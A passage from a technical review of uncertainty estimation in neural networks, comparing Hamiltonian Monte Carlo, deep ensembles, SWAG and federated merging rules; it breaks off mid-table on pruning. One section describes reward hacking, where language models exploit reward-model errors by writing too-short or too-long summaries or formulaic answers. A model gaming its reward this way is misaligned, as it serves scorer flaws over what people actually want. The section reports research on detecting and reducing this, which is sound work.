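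Trained copies can predict better than posterior samples when pixels that never varied in training change. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared it with ordinary trained networks on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average of a ResNet-20 was right 44% of the time and a single trained network 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than 5 points more accurate on clean images. Noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least damaged the Bayesian predictions but barely affected the single network. The trained network ignores an input that never varied in training, while each posterior sample multiplies it by a random weight, so a change in that input can change the prediction.

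According to Izmailov and colleagues, SWAG and deep ensembles both do well after such shifts because they stay close to optimized solutions. Good predictions on shifted data are therefore poor evidence that a spread has the posterior's shape, since these methods do well partly because their spread does not match it. This does not show that a narrow spread is right in general, because the problem comes largely from the prior, which gives corner pixels weights as large as any others. When Izmailov and colleagues replaced the first-layer prior with one whose covariance follows that of the input pixels, the variance of the corner-pixel weights became small and the Bayesian networks came close to deep ensembles on many of the corruptions, though not all.

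In directions that the data leave completely free, whether the spread matches the posterior depends on the prior. With the standard Gaussian prior, the spread of copies from one run is far too narrow, but with the modified prior the same narrow spread is roughly correct. The harm from a wide posterior also depends on the model. If the output is linear in the weights, averaging over the posterior gives the same mean prediction as the single best solution, and the extra width only adds uncertainty about a strange input. In a network with nonlinear units, the random weights also shift the mean prediction.

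## Does disagreement between copies predict errors?

Even if the spread has the wrong shape in weight space, copies could be useful if they disagree on the inputs they get wrong. Averaging their predictions usually gives better probabilities than a single copy does, and the size of their disagreement may flag the inputs on which even the average is wrong. Most experiments measure how good the averaged predictions are, which is only indirect evidence that disagreement predicts errors.

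### What disagreement measures

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*) use the Brier score to relate the benefit of averaging copies to their disagreement. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For any set of copies, their average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction equals the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes.

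Suppose two networks choose between two classes and give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If A is correct, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.5, which average 0.26, while the averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18. Averaging the predictions lowers the score by 0.08, which equals the variance between the networks summed over the two classes (0.04 each). If B is correct, the average score is 1.06 and the averaged prediction scores 0.98, so the improvement is again 0.08. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps, but we can't tell from it whether the remaining error is 0.18 or 0.98.

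Predicting error from the disagreement between copies requires an assumption about how the truth relates to the copies. If the copies are exact posterior samples and the model and prior are correct, the true function behaves like one more draw from the posterior. If the draws' predictions at some input have variance s², the truth's expected squared distance from their mean is also s², and the average of M draws has an expected squared error of s²(1 + 1/M). Disagreement then predicts the size of the error without further calibration. Copies from training have no such guarantee, so only experiments can show how well their disagreement tracks their errors.

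### Comparison with a near-exact posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) built a reference for such experiments in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They sampled the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), using the gradient over all training images at every step. Each sample took 70,248 steps. Their three chains together took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training and ran on 512 specialized processors.

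They then compared each cheaper method's averaged predictions with those of HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods chose the same class. Distance is total variation, the share of probability that must move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows roughly the best match one could expect. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

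| Method | Agreement | Distance | Agreement, corrupted | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 89.6% | 76.4% |

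The ensemble closed about two thirds of the gap between a single network and the HMC ceiling. It came about as close to HMC as SGLD did, even though only SGLD was designed to sample the posterior. This is the best evidence that independently trained networks give roughly Bayesian predictions, but on corrupted images the ensemble and HMC still chose different classes about a fifth of the time.

Methods that matched the posterior more closely sometimes made worse predictions. HMC was the least accurate method on corrupted images because, as described earlier, posterior samples keep random weights on inputs that never varied in training. The later study of this problem by Izmailov and colleagues includes an extreme case, a convolutional network trained on MNIST with a heavy-tailed prior on its weights. On digits covered with artificial fog, its Bayesian average was no better than guessing, while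 an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

The HMC comparison also tested whether low confidence identifies images from another data set. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. HMC scored 0.857 on images from CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. Not sampling the posterior properly therefore made the ensemble only slightly worse, at least for this purpose.

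The HMC chains used as the reference mixed well in their predictions but not in all their weights. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) note in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that other researchers have questioned whether the chains fully explored the posterior. The image experiments left out SWAG, which was tested only on five small regression problems, where HMC generally had the better log-likelihood.

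### Adding width around each network

An ensemble of single points ignores the width of each mode, which MultiSWAG was meant to account for. Jordahn and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether this helps. They trained 30 networks from different random starts for each of five combinations of data and architecture: two sizes of residual network on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100, a small language model on sentences from film reviews, and a graph network that predicts the energy of molecules.

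They added local structure around each network in three ways: SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and the same Laplace approximation reshaped by a learned transformation so that it need not be Gaussian. They chose the SWAG learning rate separately for each network from 21 candidates and tuned the prior variance for both Laplace methods. They then drew random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks from the 30 and averaged over 200 weight samples for each ensemble. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 test images.

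| Networks | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

SWAG clearly helps a single network, but its advantage shrinks at two networks and is gone by five. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, SWAG similarly lowered the figure from 0.215 to 0.146 for one network but raised it from 0.120 to 0.127 for twenty. SWAG still beat the plain ensemble at twenty networks only on the molecules, where the SWA averages without any spread did better than both. So where SWAG helped a large ensemble, the gain seems to have come from moving the centre to the SWA average rather than from adding spread.

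Jordahn and colleagues tested several explanations. Drawing more than 200 weight samples made no difference. Weighting the networks unequally did not help either, since the weights they fitted to validation data were almost perfectly uniform. This is mildly reassuring about the equal weights of deep ensembles, which depart from Bayes' rule, although weights fitted to predictive performance are not posterior weights.

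Shrinking the covariances did help. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ensembles of several sizes, every network's covariance was multiplied by a common factor between 0.001 and 1. In all cases but one, a smaller covariance did better than the full one. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate factor beat both the full covariance and the plain ensemble, but this advantage faded as the ensemble grew.

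Calibration probably explains much of this. Tuning makes each SWAG network's confidence match its own accuracy, but averaging the networks then makes the ensemble underconfident. On CIFAR-100 a single SWAG network was right 74.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 2 points. If its average confidence were exactly 74.4%, an ensemble of such networks could not be more confident on average, because the top probability of an average never exceeds the average of the top probabilities. The ensemble of twenty was right 79.4% of the time, so it would be underconfident by at least 5 points. Its measured calibration error was 7.9 points, against 4.9 for the plain ensemble. If this explanation is right, the local spread adds uncertainty that the differences between networks already supply, and tuning the networks jointly might recover some of the loss.

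Jordahn and colleagues measured how well each ensemble separated its own test data from an unfamiliar data set. With ten or twenty networks, ensembles with local structure still did slightly better than plain ones, but had worse likelihoods on familiar data. The best method also varied with the data set and architecture. They recommend plain ensembles to anyone who can use ten or more networks.

### Small data sets

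All those tasks had thousands of training examples. The comparison becomes unreliable when data are scarce, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on 30 to 500 examples from five regression data sets. They repeated every combination on 50 random subsets of the data and scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the actual outcome.

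They then computed the probability that one method was truly better than another, given the variation between subsets. On building-energy data, the probability that dropout was better than a deep ensemble was 1.00 with 50 examples and 0.02 with 200. On concrete strength it was 0.45 with 200 examples, so neither method was clearly better. On yacht data the ensemble did better at every size. A ranking from one small data set is therefore weak evidence of how the methods will rank on another.

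With 30 examples, 58% to 88% of SWAG runs converged, depending on the data set, and Zhan and colleagues dropped the failures before scoring. Even the runs that converged did badly on artificial data with 30 examples, where their average score was 1.40 against 0.22 for the ensemble (lower is better). Their 90% intervals contained the outcome 92% of the time, but only because they were twelve times as wide as the ensemble's. With 500 examples, SWAG's 90% intervals contained the outcome just 56% of the time.

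The ensemble's intervals were too narrow throughout. On the same artificial data, they should have covered 90% of outcomes but covered only 60% with 30 examples and 56% with 500. Each network also predicted the noise in the outcome, so the shortfall may not come from the spread alone. But the disagreement between networks did not widen the intervals enough to correct it.

### Shifted data

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tests networks on a realistic shift instead of artificial corruption. The networks label four-second windows of rodent brain and muscle recordings as waking or one of two kinds of sleep. The researchers trained them on recordings from ordinary mice and tested them on five other groups, which differed in laboratory, genotype or species. The table gives negative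 log-likelihoods for two architectures. The deep ensemble, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG each use ten networks.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.133 | 0.382 |
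| MultiSWAG | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |

MultiSWAG did no better than MultiSWA on familiar recordings, so the local spread added nothing there. Jordahn and colleagues found the same for large ensembles. The spread helped on shifted recordings, a little for U-Sleep and more for CNN-GRU, but plain ensembles still had the best likelihood for both. MultiSWAG ranked first when Sørensen and colleagues averaged each method's rank over all groups and both architectures.

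Sørensen and colleagues also tested setting aside uncertain predictions for a human to check. They ranked the windows by the entropy of the averaged prediction, removed the most uncertain first, and averaged the error rate among the remaining windows over every possible cutoff. With U-Sleep on shifted data, this average fell from 0.054 for a single network to 0.027 for the ensemble and 0.026 for MultiSWAG. With CNN-GRU, it fell from 0.055 to 0.036 for the ensemble, but MultiSWA did not improve it. Part of the gain comes from making fewer errors overall, so it does not show how much better ranking helps on its own.

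Ensembles were not clearly better than single networks at using entropy to find windows on which two human scorers disagreed. Single networks scored about 0.76 on this task, where 0.5 is chance. The epistemic part of the entropy was generally less informative than the total, as expected if scorers disagree because the signal is ambiguous.

### Could one larger network do as well?

In all these comparisons the ensemble has several times as many weights as the single network. Abe and colleagues asked whether the ensemble's advantage comes from the disagreement or just from the extra capacity.

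They first split the ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of the separate networks and the disagreement between them. If uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, these two parts add up to the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42. They then compared familiar test images with shifted ones, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks.

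The networks disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the separate networks were equally uncertain, disagreement on the two kinds differed by only a few percentage points, so it added almost no information about the shift beyond a typical single network's uncertainty. By contrast, in a small problem with exact Bayesian inference, posterior variance stayed higher on unfamiliar inputs even after a similar adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members should not be interpreted as true posterior samples.

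Next they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. For each test image, they measured how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles of matched performance. So the ensemble's networks disagreed largely on images that a bigger network would have handled better. Ensembles also had no special robustness, since they performed on shifted data as one would predict for a single network with the same performance on familiar data.

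Abe and colleagues tested only shifts that keep the same classes. When Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the networks' classes, independent networks disagreed far more than snapshots did. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, particularly since it is not always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble.

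A theoretical result supports their view for a simplified model. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study random-feature regression, in which a network's hidden layer stays at its random starting values and training fits only the output layer. If each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, exactly without weight decay and approximately when weight decay is small. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of weights.

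If the ensemble's mean is the infinitely wide model, the variance between members is the average squared distance between one finite model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures the effect of limited width. It should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/width, because each model's random features are effectively a sample, and averages over a sample vary less as the sample grows. In the limit of infinite width, all members agree everywhere, even on inputs far from the data, where a Bayesian would remain uncertain.

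The collapse does not always happen. In the theory of very wide networks described earlier, each network keeps part of its random starting function, so the copies still disagree somewhat away from the data. Random-feature models have no such starting function, because the fit determines the output layer completely. Whether real networks behave more like one or the other depends on the initialization and the training method.

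Measurements on trained networks do not show disagreement collapsing as networks grow over the range of sizes tested. Jordahn and colleagues found that averaging twenty networks instead of using one cut the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 by 37% for a smaller residual network and by 44% for a larger one with about 13 times as many weights. The gain from averaging comes from disagreement, so the larger networks still disagreed substantially. The two sizes also differed in training time, so the comparison is rough. Evidence from language models with up to 3 billion weights, described below, also suggests that disagreement persists.

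### Errors that every copy shares

A harder limit on disagreement is that copies can all make the same mistake. Suppose five copies of a classifier are each wrong on 10% of images. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 0.9% of images. If instead 6% of images mislead every copy in the same way, and their mistakes on the remaining images are independent, the majority is wrong on 6.07% of images. In about 99% of those cases all five copies agree, so disagreement can't be used to detect the error. With a hundred copies, the majority would still be wrong on 6% of images.

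Even exact posterior samples share an error, because the truth differs from their mean, and that error is typically as large as the spread between samples. Disagreement becomes misleading when the shared error is much larger than the spread. For example, if copies' predictions of a number differ with variance 0.16 and their shared error also has variance 0.16, the average of five copies has an expected squared error of 0.192, which the spread predicts well. If the typical shared error is twice as large, its variance is 0.64 and the expected squared error is 0.672, but the copies disagree exactly as much as before.

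Copies share errors because they share training data, including any mislabelled examples, as well as an architecture and, for fine-tuned models, pretrained weights. Reward models are an unusually good test of how much this matters, because optimizing another model against them tends to expose their mistakes.

### Reward-model ensembles

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers fine-tune it on pairs of responses that people have compared, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model can find responses that score well because of an error in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Such errors matter more as developers optimize more strongly against the reward model.

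Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement between reward models to guard against overoptimization. They trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, with different random seeds for the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

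Suppose the five models score one response at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another at 6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The second response has the higher mean, 2.4 to 2.0, because one model scored it 6. The first has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1.5, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 2.0 to 0.8.

Coste and colleagues measured the results with a much larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement and had also labelled the training data. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance prevented the gold score from falling as optimization continued, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement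 learning, both conservative methods reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance.

These experiments left little room for shared errors, because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and varied how much the reward models had in common. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing posts, answering as a helpful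 assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models' accuracies typically differed by about a percentage point or less. Their ratings diverged on responses chosen to score highly under one of the models. Models that shared a pretraining seed with that model overrated those responses, while models with other pretraining seeds rated them significantly lower. On the summarization and assistant tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. This held at every model size, and the gap between shared and separate pretraining did not close as the models grew.

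Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single ones, and ensembles that varied the pretraining seed generalized better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to these outputs, so no combination of their scores could penalize them. The pattern was probably in their training data, which stays the same when only the random seed changes.

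Later work has mostly made ensembles more efficient or explained these results. For example, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network of 1.3 billion weights. This multi-head model reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. However, the paper's gold model was a larger member of the same OPT family, so the test would not detect errors common to that family. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that other efficient ensembles, built from low-rank adapters or averaged weights, also vary only the fine-tuning.

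*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this failure formally. If the reward models' errors average to zero, adding reward models brings the language model trained on their mean score closer to the one the true reward would produce, at a rate the paper derives. If the errors share a bias, the language model instead converges to the one that is best under the biased mean. Adding reward models then makes the ensemble more consistent but does not remove the bias.

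### Workers that restart from a common average

Workers in Local SGD have even more in common than an ensemble of fine-tuned models. The reward models of Coste and colleagues share a pretrained network and then train separately to the end. Workers share their entire history up to the last synchronization. To a first approximation, worker m's error on an input x is

eₘ(x) = e₀(x) + g(x)ᵀdₘ,

where e₀ is the error of the workers' average weights, g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and dₘ is the worker gap. The workers disagree only through the last term. Everything the run has learned wrongly so far is in e₀, which is the same for all of them, and a larger number of workers does not reveal it.

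The last term also tends to be large on the wrong inputs. Recall the unfamiliar input in the two-direction example, and suppose that it has a gradient only along the flat direction. A typical training input has gradients of about 3.2 along the sharp direction and 0.1 along the flat one. The standard deviations of the predictions are:

| Source of the copies | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
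| Posterior | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| Workers after 5 local steps | 0.026 | 0.003 |

The posterior is about 70 times as uncertain about the unfamiliar input as about the familiar one, but the workers disagree about 8 times as much on the familiar one, so ranking inputs by worker disagreement would put these two in the wrong order. This example is extreme, because real unfamiliar inputs usually also have gradients along sharp directions, which would make the workers disagree more. Workers that use AdamW, which evens out the size of the gaps across weights, may also behave differently.

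The ensemble results above do not apply to workers, because the networks in every ensemble trained separately for at least a full fine-tuning run. If the workers stopped synchronizing and each finished the run alone, they would resemble the fine-tuning ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, which beat a single model but did not reveal the errors that came from shared pretraining. To reveal those errors too, the workers would have to separate much earlier, which would save much less computation compared with independent training.

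## What the spread costs and what it is used for

The earlier in training two copies of a network separate, the more computation it takes to finish training both. Gaps between parallel workers' copies take almost no extra computation to produce because the workers are apart for only a few steps, while a deep ensemble takes far more because each network needs its own full run. An estimate that gets the posterior's shape wrong may still be worth having if it takes little computation and its use doesn't depend on the shape.

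### Counting the cost

When workers synchronize, each one overwrites its weights with the average, which contains no information about the spread. To get the variance of each weight, every worker subtracts the new average from its old weights, squares the differences and joins a second exchange, as large as the first, that averages the squares. For a model with 12 billion weights at four bytes each, that is 48 gigabytes, which takes 77 seconds to send once over a link of 5 gigabits per second. The workers can skip this second exchange in most rounds if the spread changes slowly. They can also send each variance as a single byte, since an estimate from four copies already has a standard error of 82%.

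Keeping the correlations between weights requires storing whole gaps, each as large as the model. A buffer of 48 gaps, the largest that Dimlioglu and colleagues used, would take 2.3 terabytes for 12 billion weights. If every worker keeps its own gaps, the workers need to send only one number per gap, the dot product v·dₘ, to find the variance along a chosen direction v. Finding the main directions of the spread is harder because the workers have to send one another whole gaps.

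Prediction adds computation for as long as the model is in use. The table compares one training run with an ensemble of five. It assumes that anyone with variances draws 30 sets of weights per training run, as is usual for SWAG.

| Method | Training runs | Numbers stored per weight | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the workers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average and per-weight variances | 1 | 2 | 30 |
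| SWAG with 20 deviation vectors | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MultiSWAG | 5 | 110 | 150 |

Suppose training takes 300 passes through 50,000 images, and one training step on an image takes as much computation as three runs of the network. A full training run then takes as much computation as 45 million network runs. The ensemble needs four more training runs than SWAG, or 180 million network runs, but uses 25 fewer network runs for each prediction. After 7.2 million predictions, it has used less computation in total. It also usually predicts better, as it did in the CIFAR-100 tests of Jordahn and colleagues. The case for a single training run is strongest when training takes a very large amount of computation, as in language-model pretraining, or when the model will make few predictions.

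### Weighting each worker by its certainty

Dimlioglu and colleagues used the gaps between workers to damp updates along sharp directions. This method requires only the directions. Other methods use variances to decide how much each worker's weights should count in the merge.

If worker m estimates a weight as θₘ with variance σₘ², and the workers' errors are independent, the best weighted average is

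θ̂ = Σₘ (θₘ/σₘ²) / Σₘ (1/σₘ²), with variance 1 / Σₘ (1/σₘ²).

Suppose the first worker estimates a weight as 0.5 with variance 0.01, and the second estimates it as 0.8 with variance 0.04. Their inverse variances are 100 and 25, so the merged value is (50 + 20)/125 = 0.56, with variance 1/125 = 0.008. A plain average gives 0.65 with variance 0.0125, which is higher than the variance of the first worker's estimate alone.

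The rule matters more when workers have low variance on different weights. Suppose the first worker's best weights are (1, 0), with variances of 0.01 and 1, and the second's are (0, 1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The rule gives (0.99, 0.99), while plain averaging gives (0.5, 0.5). Weighting each worker by a single number cannot produce the right answer, because the entries of any such average add up to 1.

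When weights are correlated, the inverse of each worker's posterior covariance matrix replaces its inverse variance. If the variances are wrong, θ̂ can be worse than the plain average, so the shape of the spread matters here too.

### Federated learning as posterior inference

In federated learning, the workers are phones, hospitals or companies that train on their own data without sharing it. The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), is Local SGD with each worker weighted by its number of examples. Because the workers' data can differ greatly, training longer between synchronizations often moves the averaged model toward a poor solution.

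Al-Shedivat, Gillenwater and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging*, treat the problem as Bayesian inference. With a uniform prior, the posterior given all the data is proportional to the product of the workers' separate posteriors. If these are Gaussian, the peak of the product follows the matrix form of the merging rule. Their algorithm, FedPA, finds it without sending any matrix:

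1. Each worker starts from the shared weights θ, runs SGD for several epochs and averages its weights over each epoch. Following Mandt and colleagues, it treats each average as a posterior sample.
2. From ℓ samples it computes their mean μ and the covariance estimate aI + (1 − a)S, where S is the spread of its own samples and a is a number between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies θ − μ by the inverse of this estimate and sends the result, a vector of D numbers.
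4. The server averages these vectors and uses the result as a gradient.

If the covariance estimate is the identity matrix, the worker sends θ − μ, which is essentially the FedAvg update. Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that FedAvg implicitly assumes every worker is equally certain in all directions.

On CIFAR-100, split among 500 workers with 100 images each, FedPA reached 46.3% accuracy after 1,500 rounds, compared with 42.1% for FedAvg. FedPA reached 40% in 543 rounds, while FedAvg took 896. The gain was smaller on text, where next-word accuracy rose from 23.0% to 23.4%. With FedPA, each worker's time grows in proportion to ℓ²D and its memory to ℓD. In a timing test with 100,000 weights, FedPA's update took 4% longer than FedAvg's.

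These results don't show that the sampled covariance is right. S has rank at most ℓ − 1, so the matrix in step 2 differs from a multiple of the identity in at most ℓ − 1 directions. FedPA shrinks the update along those directions relative to the others, most strongly where the epoch averages varied most. This resembles the filter of Dimlioglu and colleagues, and could help training whether or not S resembles the posterior covariance. A network with millions of weights and 100 training images is also far from the conditions under which epoch averages are posterior samples. If the workers shuffle their data, the averages vary far less than the posterior does.

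### Inverse-variance averaging for medical scans

*FIVA* (Ukaye, Saeed and Nandakumar, 2025) applies the merging rule to each weight separately, in networks that outline organs in CT scans. Each worker estimates variances from its own SGD run in one of two ways. FIVA-G adds up the gradient noise, which gives τη² times the variance of the batch gradients. FIVA-P takes the variance of the weights over the τ local steps. The server then merges the workers' weights in proportion to each worker's share of the examples divided by its variance. It also keeps a global variance, which users need to sample K networks for prediction.

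The training data came from five public data sets that label different organs, each standing for one hospital, and a sixth was held out for testing. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Largest training set | One of the smallest | Held-out set | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.72 | 41.81 | 37.23 | 54.16 |
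| FIVA-G | 79.40 | 59.33 | 53.03 | 62.74 |
| FIVA-P | 88.02 | 55.92 | 47.36 | 65.49 |
| Training on pooled data | 72.42 | 62.44 | 46.77 | 67.31 |

The gain over FedAvg is large, and FIVA-P performs almost as well as training on pooled data. It adds little computation, but sending variances doubles the communication, and each worker needs twice the memory for training.

The Bayesian explanation for why the variances work is doubtful. In the earlier one-weight example, one worker's inputs have size 2 and another's have size 0.2. The first worker's data determine the weight far better, so its posterior variance is 100 times smaller. But its gradient noise variance is 100 times larger, so, ignoring the variance carried over from earlier rounds, FIVA-G's formula would give it a hundredth of the other worker's influence. In FIVA-P, the variance includes the steady movement of the weights, so a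 worker that has just learned a lot about a weight has less influence.

Another explanation is that FedAvg weights workers by their number of examples, which gives the largest data set 49% of the total weight and each of the two smallest about 1%. Any rule that shifted influence towards the small data sets might help them. Ukaye and colleagues did not include an equally weighted average as a baseline, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. They also warn that variance estimates become unreliable when a worker has little data.

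### The Bayesian reading of federated ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is an older way of making workers' weights match. Each worker minimizes the sum of its own loss, a penalty for moving away from the shared weights, and a linear term vₘᵀθ. After each round, it adds the remaining difference between its weights and the shared weights to vₘ, which is called a dual variable. Once the workers' weights match, −vₘ is the gradient of worker m's own loss at the shared weights.

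Swaroop, Khan and Doshi-Velez (2025) found in *Connecting Federated ADMM to Bayes* that a Bayesian calculation leads to nearly the same updates as federated ADMM. Each worker approximates the likelihood of its own data by a simple factor, called a site, and the server multiplies the sites by the prior. If every distribution is a Gaussian with the same fixed variance 1/δ in all directions, worker m's site is proportional to exp(δ vₘᵀθ), so its only parameter is the dual variable vₘ.

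Dropping the assumption of a fixed variance gives an algorithm called FedLap-Cov, in which each worker also sends a precision (inverse variance) for each of the D weights, and the server uses these precisions when it merges the workers' models. This doubles communication in each direction, from D numbers to 2D. At the end of training, FedLap-Cov was 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points more accurate than FedDyn, the best ADMM-type method tested, in four settings. The largest gain was on a tenth of the Fashion MNIST clothing images, divided unequally among ten workers, where FedLap-Cov reached 80.5% and FedDyn 74.6%. On CIFAR-10, FedLap-Cov was 0.2 points less accurate, which is within the variation between runs.

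In FedLap-Cov, each worker estimates its precisions from the Hessian of its own loss, not from the spread of copies. This requires one more pass through the worker's data per round. The method's gains are good evidence that weighting by certainty helps, but not that certainty can be estimated from leftover copies. A follow-up, *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (Möllenhoff, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2025), derives further variants from other families of distributions. One solves a quadratic problem in a single step, and another, similar to Adam, improves the accuracy of deep networks on unequal data by up to 7%.

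### When workers hold different data

The merging rule assumes that all workers estimate the same weight. If the second worker in the two-worker example had reported 1.5 instead of 0.8, the estimates would be 4.5 standard deviations apart, but the formula would still give a variance of 0.008. A gap that large is strong evidence that the workers' best weights differ. Statisticians who combine medical studies handle this by adding a second variance for real differences between studies.

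In Local SGD, differences between the workers' data inflate the spread. Suppose the workers' average gradients for some weight differ with standard deviation 0.1, and the noise in one batch has standard deviation 1. If we ignore curvature, after τ steps at learning rate η, batch noise adds τη² to the variance between workers, because it is independent from step to step. The difference in data adds 0.01τ²η², because it pushes each worker the same way at every step. It contributes about a twentieth as much as the noise after five steps, but five times as much after 500. More data from the same workers wouldn't remove this part of the spread, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about which weights fit the combined data.

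Workers' predictions can be merged instead of their weights, but the right way to merge them also depends on how the data are divided. The Bayesian committee machine multiplies the workers' predictive distributions and divides by the prior prediction once for every worker beyond the first. Hasan, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space* that this makes predictions overconfident when the workers hold similar data. For example, if five workers each correctly give class A a probability of 80% and class B 20%, and the prior is 50% for each, multiplying raises the probability of A to 99.9% because it treats the workers as independent sources of evidence. Averaging gives the correct 80%.

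Multiplying the workers' predictions is right when their data are completely separate. If only one of five workers has trained on inputs similar to the current one, it predicts 80% and the other four fall back on the prior's 50%. The normalized product is 80%, while the average is 56%, which is underconfident.

Real data usually lie in between, so Hasan and colleagues blend the product and the average and tune the blend on data held by the server. They then train a single network to imitate the blend, so that each prediction requires running only one network. On a wine-quality task with five workers, the negative log-likelihood was 3.06 for the product, 2.57 for the average, 2.05 for the blend and 1.34 for the single network.

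The regression data were sorted so that each worker trained on a different part, yet the product did worse than the average on all five data sets. The separation was probably incomplete. Another likely reason is that the theory assumes each model returns to the prior prediction far from its own data, and neural networks often don't.

### Pruning by signal-to-noise

Variances can also help identify which weights a network can do without. Pruning by signal-to-noise ranks the weights by |mean|/(standard deviation) and sets those with the lowest ratios to zero. This ranking is exactly justified for a true posterior near a quadratic minimum, where removing a weight with ratio r and letting the other weights readjust raises the total loss by r²/2. The loss rises by 0.125 for a ratio of 0.5 and by 50 for a ratio of 10.

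The ranking depends on where the standard deviations come from. In the earlier example with 50,000 training examples and curvatures of 10 and 0.01, we can take each direction to be a single weight of size 0.03.

| Source of the standard deviation | Ratio, sharp weight | Ratio, flat weight |
|---|---|---|
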